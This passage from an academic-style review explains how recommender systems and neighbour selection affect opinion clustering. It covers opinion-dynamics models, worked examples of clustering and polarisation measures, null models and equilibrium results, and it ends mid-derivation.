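# Echo chambers and recommender systems: how neighbour selection and recommendation change opinion clustering

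## Opinions, networks and recommenders: the basic model

An echo chamber is a part of a social network where people mostly see opinions close to their own. A recommender system is a program that suggests accounts to follow or chooses which posts appear in a user's feed. Critics have long suspected that recommenders create echo chambers and thereby divide the public. Researchers in sociology, physics, computer science and control engineering study this using models of opinion dynamics, which are rules for how a person's opinion changes when they encounter the opinions of others.

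In these models, an opinion is a number representing a person's position on one issue. In the example given by Davidson and Ye (2025) in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, opinions on the statement that COVID-19 vaccinations are safe and effective range from −1 (complete rejection) through 0 (neutrality) to +1 (complete support). Other models use a scale from 0 to 1. A network consists of people and the links between them, and a link may run only one way, as when a user follows a celebrity who does not follow back. A person's neighbours are those they link to directly, such as the people whose accounts they follow.

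Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be linked. It can arise because people pick similar neighbours or because neighbours influence each other, and a single snapshot of a network is not enough to distinguish the two causes. Some designers assume homophily. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, penalise their model recommender for showing linked users very different material, reasoning that people who interact tend to share preferences.

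Local homogeneity is how similar the opinions of linked people are, and opinion polarisation is how spread out or split opinions are across the whole population. A recommender can change either one without the other. Suppose two people hold −1 and two hold +1. Neighbours all agree if each person links only to the one who shares their opinion, and none agree if each links only to opponents, but the population is equally split in both cases. If all four people move to 0, neighbours still agree perfectly in the first network, but the split is gone.

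### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Concern about echo chambers predates the modern feed. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the 2000 US presidential election and to *Republic.com*, a 2001 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein attributes echo chambers to people's free choices. In a March 2017 interview on Harvard Law School's website, he said that many people love reading what confirms their opinions, and so sort themselves into echo chambers. He also said that people who listen to others like themselves probably become more extreme and more confident, an effect called group polarisation. He declined to say that people in general had become more isolated from diverse views.

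The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in 2011 and described it to The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". The slides for his London School of Economics lecture, *The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011), list its new features as "Unique", "Invisible" and "Passive", because each user has their own bubble, cannot see its edges and did not ask for it. An echo chamber involves more than one person, so *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) classes the filter bubble as an outcome for individuals and the echo chamber as an outcome for the whole system.

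Alatawi and colleagues, following the philosopher Nguyen, require that members of an echo chamber not only hold similar opinions but also discredit and exclude outside voices. On that view, filter bubbles and echo chambers need opposite treatments, because contrary evidence can burst a filter bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. The standard models have no variable for trust in outsiders, so they can only represent people who mostly meet opinions like their own. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no single canonical definition. It cites a systematic review that attributes much of the disagreement about whether echo chambers exist to differences in how researchers define and measure them.

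### The feedback loop

Opinions affect what people click and whom they follow. The recommender learns from those clicks and follows, and its next suggestions affect the next opinions. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, wrote this loop out for a single reader of a news aggregator. The reader has an opinion o between −1 and +1, and every article takes one side of the issue, p = −1 or p = +1. After each headline the reader's opinion becomes

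o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

where α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1. They set the pull of the reader's original prejudice, present opinion and latest headline. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½·o·p, so someone at 0.2 clicks on 60% of the articles from the positive side and 40% of the others. The recommender records the share of clicks that each side has earned. It shows the more successful side with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε, in order to keep exploring.

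Suppose a reader's opinion starts at 0.2, and prejudice and headlines have equal weight (α = γ). If the aggregator picks sides at random with equal probability, the opinion fluctuates around 0.1 and the reader clicks half the time. If the recommender has settled on the positive side and shows only positive articles, the opinion rises to 0.6 and the click rate to 80%. With ε at 0.1, the opinion averages 0.5 and the click rate 70%. A run of chance clicks can also settle the recommender on the negative side, even though the reader started out slightly positive. That would move the reader's opinion to −0.4, at which point the reader really does prefer negative articles.

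In simulations and mathematical analysis, Rossi and colleagues found that personalised recommendations favour more extreme opinions, and that more extreme opinions bring more clicks. Adding randomness weakens the push towards extremes but also reduces clicks. The model assumes that every headline moves the reader's opinion, whether or not the reader clicks, so a preference for agreeable news affects opinion only through the recommender. This makes the recommender's role easier to isolate. The result is less general because the model also places all articles at the two ends of the opinion scale, leaving nothing moderate to recommend.

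Davidson and Ye relaxed that second assumption. Their simulated users scroll through an endless feed of items with positions all along the opinion scale. They can like, dislike or ignore each item, and they vary in how long they watch it. Populations that began with mostly neutral opinions were more prone to polarise, while the feed did not worsen polarisation in already polarised populations. Viral items, which the recommender pushed to many users at once, could reduce polarisation. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who can resist the recommender, deciding whether to consume a recommendation so as to limit the drift in their own opinions.

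All of these effects can occur without a network. Mariano and Frasca combine the recommender and the neighbours in one equation, in which a user's opinion responds to neighbours, recommendations, the user's inner beliefs and the user's views on related topics. Their recommender earns a reward when its suggestions match users' opinions, a stand-in for engagement, and is penalised for polarisation and for pushing too hard. If the penalties are too weak relative to the reward, there may be no best policy, or the best policy may make opinions diverge.

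### Where selection enters

Users choose some of their neighbours themselves, by following, befriending and unfollowing. People recommenders suggest further accounts, but a suggestion changes the network only if the user accepts it. Feed ranking selects and orders the posts a user sees, and can do so without changing any links.

A researcher who has only the list of followed accounts can see a new follow, which lasts until someone ends it, but will miss changes in how the feed is ranked. The ranking can change between two visits on the same day, burying posts from a neighbour whom the user still follows or bringing in a stranger's. Neighbour selection and recommendation also affect each other. A user may unfollow someone because the feed kept showing that person's angriest posts, and a people recommender may suggest like-minded accounts because it learned from choices that users had made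 on their own.

### Three rules for changing an opinion

What follows from any of this depends on how people respond to the opinions they meet. The oldest of the standard rules is averaging. The social psychologist French proposed it in 1956 and DeGroot generalised it in 1974. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, write it as

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

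Here xᵢ is the opinion of person i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each person's weights, including the weight on their own opinion, add up to 1. All the kinds of selection described above change these weights. Unfollowing someone sets a weight to zero, accepting a suggestion creates a new one, and ranking a feed raises some weights and lowers others.

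Proskurnikov and Tempo use an example with three people in a row. In each round, the middle person averages all three opinions, and each outer person averages their own opinion with the middle one. If the three start at 0.7, 0 and 0, their opinions are 0.35, 0.23 and 0 after one round and 0.29, 0.19 and 0.12 after two. With further rounds, all three approach 0.2. If the middle person had started at 0.7 and the others at 0, all three would have approached 0.3, because more people listen to the middle person.

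This group agreed because each new opinion is an average of old ones. The highest opinion can therefore never rise and the lowest can never fall, and the gap between them closes as long as influence flows between them. If everyone gives some weight to their own current opinion, the group reaches consensus from any starting point if and only if at least one person's influence reaches everybody else, directly or through a chain. Without that weight, consensus can fail even when this condition holds. For example, two people who each copy the other completely will swap opinions forever. With it, two tight clusters will eventually agree even if only one pair of people listen to each other across the divide. Homophily on its own therefore only delays consensus, though the delay may be very long and the network will look like two echo chambers in the meantime.

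Real societies do not reach universal agreement, but nearly every early model of this type did. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split. A split can last if groups stop influencing each other entirely. It can also last if some people are stubborn. If the two outer people in the row never change their minds, the middle one settles halfway between them. Disagreement can even last when a person only gradually becomes harder to influence. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, consider a person who listens to an immovable partner with a weight that shrinks over time. If the weight falls as 1/t, the two still come to agree, but if it falls as 1/t², the listener stops halfway to the partner's opinion.

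Friedkin and Johnsen built a milder stubbornness into everybody. In their 1990 model each person keeps a fixed inner opinion, the one they started with, and mixes it with the average of the others:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

The number gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the person's attachment to the inner opinion. When gᵢ = 0, the rule is the same as DeGroot's. Suppose two neighbours have inner opinions of 0.2 and 0.5, and each gives half their weight to their inner opinion and half to the other person. They settle at 0.3 and 0.4, closer than they began but still apart. Under DeGroot averaging with equal weights, both would reach 0.35 after one round. Hegselmann and Krause show that people in the Friedkin-Johnsen model reach consensus only if everyone with some attachment to their inner opinion agreed at the start. They repeat a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which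 opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, although plain averaging with the same weights would have brought everyone to 75.

*Towards Consensus* (2022) uses a variant in which a person's inner opinion has a weight of 1 and each link adds its own weight, so a person with many strong links holds less tightly to the inner opinion. A single matrix formula gives the exact opinions at which this variant settles, which explains why it is popular in mathematical work on recommenders.

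The third rule, bounded confidence, makes influence depend on the opinions themselves: people respond only to opinions within a set distance of their own. As Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, recounts, two groups presented such models independently in 2000. In the version of Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, people meet in random pairs, and those who differ too much do not bother to discuss, whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, give the rule for two people with opinions x and x′. If the gap between them is smaller than the confidence limit d, then

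new x = x + μ·(x′ − x)
new x′ = x′ + μ·(x − x′)

and otherwise nothing happens. The step μ lies between 0 and 0.5. With opinions of 0.2 and 0.5, a limit of 0.4 and a step of 0.5, the gap of 0.3 is inside the limit, so each person moves by 0.15 and both end at 0.35. With a limit of 0.2 they stay at 0.2 and 0.5, however often they meet.

Hegselmann and Krause drop the pairs. In their version everyone moves at the same moment to the plain average of all opinions within the limit ε, their own included:

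xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

They started 625 people at random points between 0 and 1. In single runs from the same start, a limit of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. The two camps form even though a chain of small differences in opinion connects everyone at the start. People near the ends of the scale have others on only one side of them, so they move inward and form clusters. These clusters pull in the people between them and the centre until the middle empties and the chain breaks, which is permanent under this rule.

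Models in which agents meet in pairs give similar results. Weisbuch and colleagues found that a limit of d produces roughly 1/(2d) clusters, rounded down, so a limit of 0.2 gives two. But when 8 of 200 agents were more tolerant, with a limit of 0.4 while the rest had 0.2, two clusters formed and lasted for a while before those 8 slowly drew them together into one. A short simulation may therefore end before the clusters merge and make the division look permanent.

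All three rules only average opinions, so no opinion can move outside the group's initial range. The rules can explain why clusters last, but not Sunstein's second claim, that like-minded people talk each other into positions more extreme than any of them held before. Modelling that requires another mechanism, such as content from outside the group or a tendency to move away from opponents.

### Kinds of evidence

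A mathematical result is certain wherever its assumptions hold, and most such results on recommenders assume one of the rules above, usually Friedkin-Johnsen because it is the easiest to solve. Simulations can handle rules that are hard to analyse mathematically, such as bounded confidence on a network that keeps changing. They can also compare the same population with and without the recommender, which no platform offers. Pappalardo and colleagues, who reviewed 144 articles, caution that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and seldom reveal unexpected effects. In a newer type of simulation, language models play the users and read and write actual posts. This removes the need to choose an update formula, but it also leaves no explicit formula to inspect, and whether the agents change their minds as people do is a separate question.

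Persuasion experiments test the update rule directly by showing people views that agree or conflict with their own and measuring their opinions before and after. These experiments are usually short and leave out the rest of the platform. Observational studies of real platforms cover millions of users and their actual links, but they can rarely separate the recommender's effect from what users would have chosen anyway, and the companies hold most of the data.

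Experiments that randomly assign users to different feeds can make that separation, but users with the altered feed still post to friends who kept the old one. Some of the effect therefore reaches the comparison group, and the difference between the groups may misstate what would happen if the platform changed everyone's feed at once.

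## How opinion clustering is measured

With each of these kinds of evidence, researchers need to measure how clustered opinions are. Some measures compare people's opinions with their neighbours', some describe the whole population, and some use only the links between groups. One measure can rise while another falls on the same network.

A network of six people shows the differences and is small enough to calculate by hand. The six form two triangles. Everyone is linked to the other two people in their triangle, and one further link joins a person in the first triangle to a person in the second. These two people have three neighbours each, and the other four have two. Opinions run from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). At the start, everyone in the first triangle holds +1 and everyone in the second holds −1, so each triangle is a clear echo chamber.

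### Closeness between neighbours

The echo chamber index (ECI) is the average closeness of opinion between people and their neighbours. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MTOS*, a study that simulates opinions with language-model agents, define it as

ECI = (1/N)·Σᵢ [average over neighbours j of (1 − |vᵢ − vⱼ|/4)]

where N is the number of people, vᵢ is the opinion of person i, and 4 is the widest possible gap on this scale. The index runs from 0, where all neighbours are at opposite extremes, to 1, where all neighbours agree. In the example, four people agree with both of their neighbours and score 1. The two connecting people each have two neighbours at closeness 1 and one at closeness 0.5, so they score 0.83. The average over all six is 0.94.

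If all six people hold +1, ECI rises to 1. If the two triangles nearly agree, with one at +0.1 and the other at −0.1, it is 0.99. If they move to the extremes, +2 and −2, it falls to 0.89. A high ECI can therefore indicate either an echo chamber or a society in which everyone agrees, and the index drops as two existing camps grow further apart. When opinions are spread evenly over the scale and links are random, the average gap is a third of the scale and ECI is about 0.67, so an ECI of 0 does not represent chance.

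Zuo and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the share of each person's neighbours whose opinion lies within a set limit of their own, averaged over everyone. They call it a neighbour correlation index, although it doesn't calculate a correlation. In the example it is 0.89 for any limit up to 2, because each connecting person has one distant neighbour out of three. The choice of limit matters more when the camps are close. With the triangles at +0.1 and −0.1, a limit of 0.1 still gives 0.89, but a limit of 0.5 gives 1. Consensus gives 1 under every limit, so this measure has the same weakness as ECI.

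### Correlation between people and their neighbours

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced the neighbour correlation index (NCI) in its more usual form. For each person they take two numbers, the person's own opinion and the average opinion of the people they follow. NCI is the Pearson correlation between these two numbers across the whole population:

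NCI = corr(vᵢ, average of vⱼ over the neighbours j of i)

The correlation is 1 when the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. In the example, the people who hold +1 have neighbour averages of 1, 1 and ⅓, and those who hold −1 have averages of −1, −1 and −⅓. Both sets of numbers have a mean of zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. This gives 4.67/√(6 × 4.22), or 0.93.

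Multiplying every opinion by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. NCI is therefore 0.93 whether the opinions in the triangles are ±2, ±1 or ±0.1, so it does not measure how far apart the camps are. If everyone holds +1, NCI is undefined because opinions do not vary and the formula divides zero by zero. Close to consensus, NCI is defined but depends on tiny differences in opinion. This is a practical problem for simulations in which people average their opinions. Zuo and colleagues, for example, report runs in which NCI rose while the spread of opinions shrank.

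NCI can be 1 even when nobody shares an opinion with anyone they follow, although Cinus and colleagues describe that value as meaning that each person has exactly the same opinion as everyone they follow. For example, six people in a ring, each following their two neighbours, could have opinions 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1. The person at 2 has neighbours who average 1, each person at 1 has neighbours who average 0.5, and everyone's neighbours average exactly half of that person's own opinion. NCI is therefore 1, although no two neighbours share an opinion. ECI is 0.67, the value that evenly spread opinions produce by chance.

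*Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expands NCI differently, as "Normalized Clustering Index". Its verbal description of the measure matches that of Cinus and colleagues, but its printed formula adds up correlations between pairs of single opinions, and correlation is undefined for two single numbers.

### Spread across the population and disagreement across links

Variance is the usual measure of opinion polarisation. It is the average squared distance from the mean opinion v̄:

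variance = (1/N)·Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

On a scale from −2 to 2, the variance of opinions lies between 0 and 4. It is 1 when the triangles hold ±1, 4 when they hold ±2, 0.01 when they hold ±0.1 and 0 when everyone agrees. Variance therefore measures how far apart opinions are, which NCI does not, but it takes no account of who is linked to whom. It also cannot distinguish two camps from a wide, even spread. Opinions distributed evenly from −2 to 2 have a variance of 1.33, which is higher than that of two camps at +1 and −1. A histogram of the opinions shows whether there are separate camps.

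Global disagreement applies squared distances to neighbours. In the version that Wang and Liu's group use in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, it is

GD = (1/2N)·Σᵢ [average over neighbours j of (vᵢ − vⱼ)²]

and it ranges from 0 to 8 on this scale. In the example only the connecting link joins people who differ. Each connecting person has one squared gap of 4 among three neighbours, an average of 1.33, and the other four people have 0. The total is 2.67, and dividing by 12 gives 0.22. Without the factor of one half the answer would be 0.44, so readers have to check the formula before they compare values from two papers.

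Suppose two people, one from each triangle and neither of them a connecting person, swap opinions. There are still three people at +1 and three at −1, but most links now join people with opposite opinions. The table compares this mixed arrangement with the others.

| Opinions | ECI | NCI | Variance | Global disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles at +1 and −1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Triangles at +2 and −2 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.89 |
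| Triangles at +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Everyone at +1 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, at +1 and −1 | 0.64 | −0.73 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Mixed, at +0.39 and −0.39 | 0.86 | −0.73 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Global disagreement in the mixed arrangement at ±1 can fall from 1.44 to 0.22 in two ways. People can sort themselves into the two triangles without anyone becoming more moderate, which creates echo chambers, or they can keep their places in the network and move their opinions most of the way towards the centre, which reduces the division. Variance distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 1 in the first and drops to 0.15 in the second.

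In a large population, half the squared opinion gap between two people picked at random equals the variance on average. Dividing global disagreement by variance therefore shows whether neighbours are closer in opinion than strangers. A ratio near 1 means that links have little to do with opinion. The sorted triangles have a ratio of 0.22 at every distance between the camps, and the mixed arrangement has a ratio of 1.44.

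The name of a measure can also mislead. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, by Wang and colleagues, defines "polarization" as the sum of the opinion distances between connected users, divided by the square of the number of users. The sorted triangles score 0.11 and the mixed arrangement 0.56, so the same people with the same opinions count as five times as "polarised" when they are connected mostly to opponents as when they are connected mostly to allies. In this report's terms, the formula measures a kind of disagreement between neighbours, and a fall in it may be a sign of segregation.

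### Separation between groups

All of these measures stop at a person's immediate neighbours, except for variance, which ignores the network. The random walk controversy score (RWC) looks further. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, designed it to capture how likely a user on one side of a debate is to meet prominent voices from the other. They divide the network into two sides, X and Y, and mark the best-connected people on each. A walk starts from a random person on a randomly chosen side, moves from neighbour to neighbour at random, and stops on reaching any of the marked people. After many walks,

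RWC = P_XX·P_YY − P_YX·P_XY

where P_YX, for example, is the share of the walks ending on side X that had started on side Y. The score runs from −1 to 1. Since the walks that end on a given side must have started on one side or the other, the formula simplifies to P_XX + P_YY − 1. If 90% of the walks that end on each side also began there, RWC is 0.8. If half of them did, it is 0.

In the two triangles, the best-connected person in each triangle is the one linked to the other triangle. A walk can leave a triangle only through this person, and it stops there, so every walk ends in the triangle where it began and RWC is 1. The score is the same however far apart the camps' opinions are. It would be 1 even if all six people agreed, provided that the researcher had assigned the sides from the pattern of links. Cinus and colleagues instead assign them from opinions, splitting a scale from 0 to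 1 in the middle. Under their rule, if everyone agrees on an opinion away from the middle, one side is empty and RWC cannot be computed.

Modularity is a simpler measure of the same kind. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the same people, each with the same number of links, were connected at random. For the two triangles, that is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Researchers who report modularity or RWC often use "polarization" to mean what this report calls segregation.

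### Keeping the levels apart

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, built a set of indices for separate levels of the problem. Opinions in their simulations run from −1 to +1. Their homophily index begins with ρ, the share of the accounts a person follows whose opinions lie within a limit ε of that person's own, averaged over everyone. They then rescale it so that chance scores 0 and complete agreement among neighbours scores 1:

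I_h = max(0, (ρ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀))

Here ρ₀ is the share expected at the start, when opinions and links are random. For evenly spread opinions it is ε − ε²/4, or about 0.40 at the paper's limit of ε = 0.45. On the paper's scale, the triangles at ±1 become triangles at ±0.5, with a ρ of 0.89 and an index of 0.82. The index is 1 for triangles that nearly agree, so on its own it has the same weakness as ECI. For the mixed arrangement, ρ is only 0.28, which is below chance, and the formula returns 0. The index therefore cannot reveal when people are linked to opponents more often than expected by chance.

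Two further indices compare distributions of opinion gaps. The global index, I_p, uses the gaps between all pairs of people, and the local index, I_s, uses only pairs in which one follows the other. In the triangles, 9 of the 15 pairs of people disagree, but only 1 of the 7 linked pairs does. Zhao and colleagues measure how far each distribution is from the one that random opinions would produce, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They divide the result by the same divergence for a fully clustered population:

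I_p = D(all pairs, random)/D(fully clustered, random)

I_s has the same form, with linked pairs in place of all pairs. A value of 0 corresponds to the random state. A value of 1 means complete local agreement for I_s and the greatest separation of opinions for I_p. The three indices coincide only when groups are perfectly separate and agree internally. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that I_p poorly describes populations with more than two camps, and they consider the indices more useful for comparing events on the same platform than as absolute values.

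Their last index, the pathway index, measures the order in which the network segregates and opinions divide. It is defined as I_w = ∫ I_h dI_p, the area under the curve that a simulation traces when I_h is plotted against I_p. The area is 1 if the network segregates completely, taking I_h to 1, before opinions divide and take I_p from 0 to 1. It is 0 if opinions divide completely before any segregation. Two simulations with the same final state can therefore have very different scores. The index can be calculated only after a simulation has settled, so it could not warn a platform in time.

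Another approach is to test whether a particular group qualifies as an echo chamber. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *JECHO*, propose three conditions, all of which a group must meet. The variance of opinion inside it must be low, its mean opinion must be far from that of the population, and it must have few outgoing links relative to its internal ones. Each triangle in the original example has an internal variance of 0 and a mean 1 away from the population's. It has one outgoing link for every six internal ones, because the formula counts each internal link once in each direction. No group in a population in consensus meets the second condition, since every group has the same mean. However, the same condition also excludes a closed circle of moderates in a population whose average is moderate, no matter how little its members hear from outside.

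### Choosing a null model

A network's score means little without the scores it would get if opinions were assigned at random. There are 20 ways to distribute three opinions of +1 and three of −1 among the six people. Across all 20, ECI averages 0.70, global disagreement 1.2 and NCI −0.42. The average NCI is negative because, in a group this small, three of each person's five possible neighbours hold the opposite opinion. The sorted network is much more clustered than average, but two of the 20 arrangements sort the triangles perfectly, so random assignment would produce such a network 10% of the time.

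This comparison tests whether links and opinions are correlated, but testing whether a recommender caused the correlation requires a second simulation. Cinus and colleagues generate a set of starting networks, run each one with and without the recommender, and average the difference in the final score. They repeat this 500 times for each setting and use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of results, to check that the difference is larger than chance variation. In their model, however, links change only when someone accepts a recommendation, so the network stays fixed without a recommender. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of these particular recommendations with the effect of replacing any links at all.

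Zhao and colleagues use a recommender that picks posts at random as their null model. Their simulated users still unfollow people they disagree with and follow people whose posts they agree with, so the difference between this run and one with the algorithm being studied comes from how the algorithm selects posts, not from the users' own choices. A study of recommenders should ideally compare its algorithm with both random recommendations and no recommendations. The first comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm's preference for certain people or posts, and the second measures the effect of the service as a whole.

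Researchers can't rerun a network observed on a platform, so they compare it with versions in which the links have been shuffled. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) kept each user's number of links and randomised everything else, then divided each shuffled network into two sides again and recalculated its score. A Twitter network about a British election debate in 2015 had an RWC of 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27, so nearly half of the score reflected the network's size and the distribution of links among users. A Finnish network for the transgender rights hashtag #translaw had a higher RWC of 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74, so it showed no sign of division by this comparison.

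Salloum and colleagues found that all eight structural scores they tested, including RWC and modularity, gave high values on random networks. They then adjusted the scores using shuffled versions of 203 Twitter networks already labelled as polarised or not. The adjustment made the scores 38% to 220% better at telling polarised networks from unpolarised ones, and most of the adjusted scores did better than the best unadjusted one.

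Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, traced RWC's bias to walks that start from one of the marked people. Such a walk has already reached its endpoint, so it always counts as staying on its own side. This hardly matters with ten marked people in a network of thousands, but it can in a small network. Cinus and colleagues mark roughly the best-connected 5% of 400 people. Their comparison with a run without the recommender should remove much of the resulting bias, but any raw score would still contain it.

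Preti and colleagues object to correcting scores afterwards because different ways of shuffling give different baselines, and it is unclear whether people should keep their side when their links change. Their own measure, DSP, treats everyone as a possible source of information instead of marking particular people. It calculates what share of the information reaching each person comes from each side. Exposure to one's own side raises the score and exposure to the other lowers it, with weights that stop the larger group from dominating. The expected score is 0 when links and sides are random, which makes a single value easier to interpret. However, someone still has to specify the two sides, and DSP does not measure how far apart their opinions are.

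### Which measures to report together

*Decoding Echo Chambers* warns that no single metric can establish that echo chambers exist, and the six-person example supports this. In *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023) similarly judge that each existing estimate of polarisation is insensitive to at least one of three things: how extreme opinions are, how far people sort into echo chambers, and how those echo chambers are arranged in the network. They propose a single measure to capture all three, based on the distance between sets of opinions across the network. A combined score makes it easy to rank debates, but a change in the score does not show which of the three has changed.

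A small set of separate measures is more informative for studying a recommender. Variance and a histogram together show how divided the population is. NCI shows whether people are sorted by opinion, and global disagreement shows how wide the gaps between neighbours are. Where links can change, modularity or an adjusted RWC also shows whether the network is splitting into groups. If variance and global disagreement both fall towards zero, people are coming to agree, whatever the NCI value. If variance holds steady while global disagreement falls and NCI rises, people are sorting themselves by opinion, but the population is as divided as before. If the camps then move apart, variance rises, and global disagreement may rise too because the few links between them now span a wider gap. ECI can replace global disagreement, but not variance, where a scale from 0 to 1 is easier to read. A study should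 report all of these measures at the start and end of the run, alongside the values from the null models.

### Inferring opinions from platform data

In a simulation, researchers know every opinion exactly, but on a real platform they have to estimate opinions from whom people follow, what they share or what they write. Garimella and colleagues studied 20 Twitter topics from 2015, ten controversial (such as an Indian ban on beef) and ten not (such as Mother's Day). For each topic, they built a network of the people taking part and used a program called METIS to look for a division into two sides that cut few links.

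Garimella and colleagues tried several ways of linking users to distinguish controversial topics from others. Retweets worked best, but only when a link required at least two between a pair of users, because a single retweet was too weak a sign of agreement. They excluded retweets with an added comment. Links between users who follow each other also distinguished the controversial topics. When they linked users who had posted the same hashtag, web address or news site, the two sides overlapped heavily even on bitter controversies, because opponents often use the same words and cite the same articles. The tone of posts was more useful. Widely varying sentiment was a reliable sign of controversy, though it does not show which side a given user is on.

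The finding can also depend on which interactions count as links. Garimella and colleagues describe a study of American midterm elections in which Conover and colleagues found that the network of retweets was sharply divided by party, but the network of mentions was not. People retweet their allies and mention their opponents, so measuring only retweets would show echo chambers where measuring only mentions would show conversation across party lines.

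Inferring opinions from links raises a more basic difficulty, because the measures then compare links with labels derived from those same links. Six people linked in a plain ring belong to no camps, but a program told to split them into two equal groups by breaking the fewest links will produce two arcs of three people. If one arc is labelled +1 and the other −1, NCI is 0.58, although the labels reflect only the shape of the ring. Larger networks give such a program many more possible cuts. Salloum and colleagues therefore divided each shuffled network afresh before scoring it, so that the comparison included the program's tendency to find sides that don't exist.

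Labels of +1 and −1 also hide how strongly people hold their views. When the two sides are equal in size, the variance is always 1, however strong or weak the users' views are. If 90% of users are on one side, the variance falls to 0.36, even if nobody has become more moderate. A study that uses these labels can measure sorting but cannot show that opinions have moved apart.

Estimates on a continuous scale avoid this but have their own errors. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, this adds 0.25 to global disagreement, raising it from 0.22 to 0.47 in the two triangles, and in a large population it also adds 0.25 to variance. It also pulls NCI towards zero. The population therefore looks more divided than it is, and neighbours look less alike. Errors that neighbours share have the opposite effect on NCI. If a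 method estimates users' opinions from the accounts they follow, two people who follow the same accounts receive similar estimates even if their opinions differ. Cinus and colleagues' measure would then show a strong echo chamber that was partly a product of the estimation method.

The safest design takes opinions from a source independent of the links, such as a survey of the same users, and checks the estimates against it. Even then, the results depend on who is sampled. People who read without posting leave no shares or text, and different kinds of link capture different users. For the beef ban, Garimella and colleagues' retweet network had 21,590 people and their follower network 9,525. Because opponents often use different hashtags, searching for only one may miss an entire side, so Garimella and colleagues expanded each topic to include related hashtags. *A Systematic Review of Echo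 Chamber Research* (2024) adds that studies look for echo chambers at the level of individual users, groups or entire platforms, and that samples remain biased even when researchers try to correct for it. An accurate finding about the most active participants in one heated debate may reveal little about the platform's other users.

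## Mathematical results on recommenders and disagreement

For some influence rules, researchers can solve for a population's final opinions and calculate how a recommender changes them. Most of these results use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which each person has a fixed inner opinion.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium

In the variant most common in this work, person i's inner opinion sᵢ has a weight of 1, and the link between persons i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is the same in both directions. Each person's new opinion is

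zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·zⱼ)/(1 + dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total weight of that person's links. Opinions stop changing once this equation holds for everybody at the same time. Multiplying both sides by 1 + dᵢ and moving the neighbours' opinions to the left gives

zᵢ + dᵢ·zᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·zⱼ = sᵢ

There is one such equation for each person, and a matrix called the Laplacian, L, combines them. It has a row and a column for every person, with dᵢ on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. The second and third terms of the equation are then person i's entry in Lz, so the whole set of equations becomes (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix. The solution is

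z = (I + L)⁻¹s

The inverse always exists, so each network has exactly one equilibrium for a given set of inner opinions. The final opinions have the same mean as the inner ones, and their variance is never larger than that of the inner opinions.

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, describe the equilibrium with two totals:

polarisation P = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²
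disagreement D = Σ over links of wᵢⱼ·(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

P is the variance multiplied by the number of people. D is a total version of global disagreement that counts each link once.

### Two camps of two people

Suppose two people have inner opinions of +1 and two have −1. Each person's links have a total weight of 1, of which c goes to one person on the other side and 1 − c to their ally. By symmetry, one pair settles at some opinion z and the other at −z. The update rule requires 2z = 1 + (1 − c)z − cz, so z = 1/(1 + 2c). This gives

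P = 4/(1 + 2c)²
D = 8c/(1 + 2c)²

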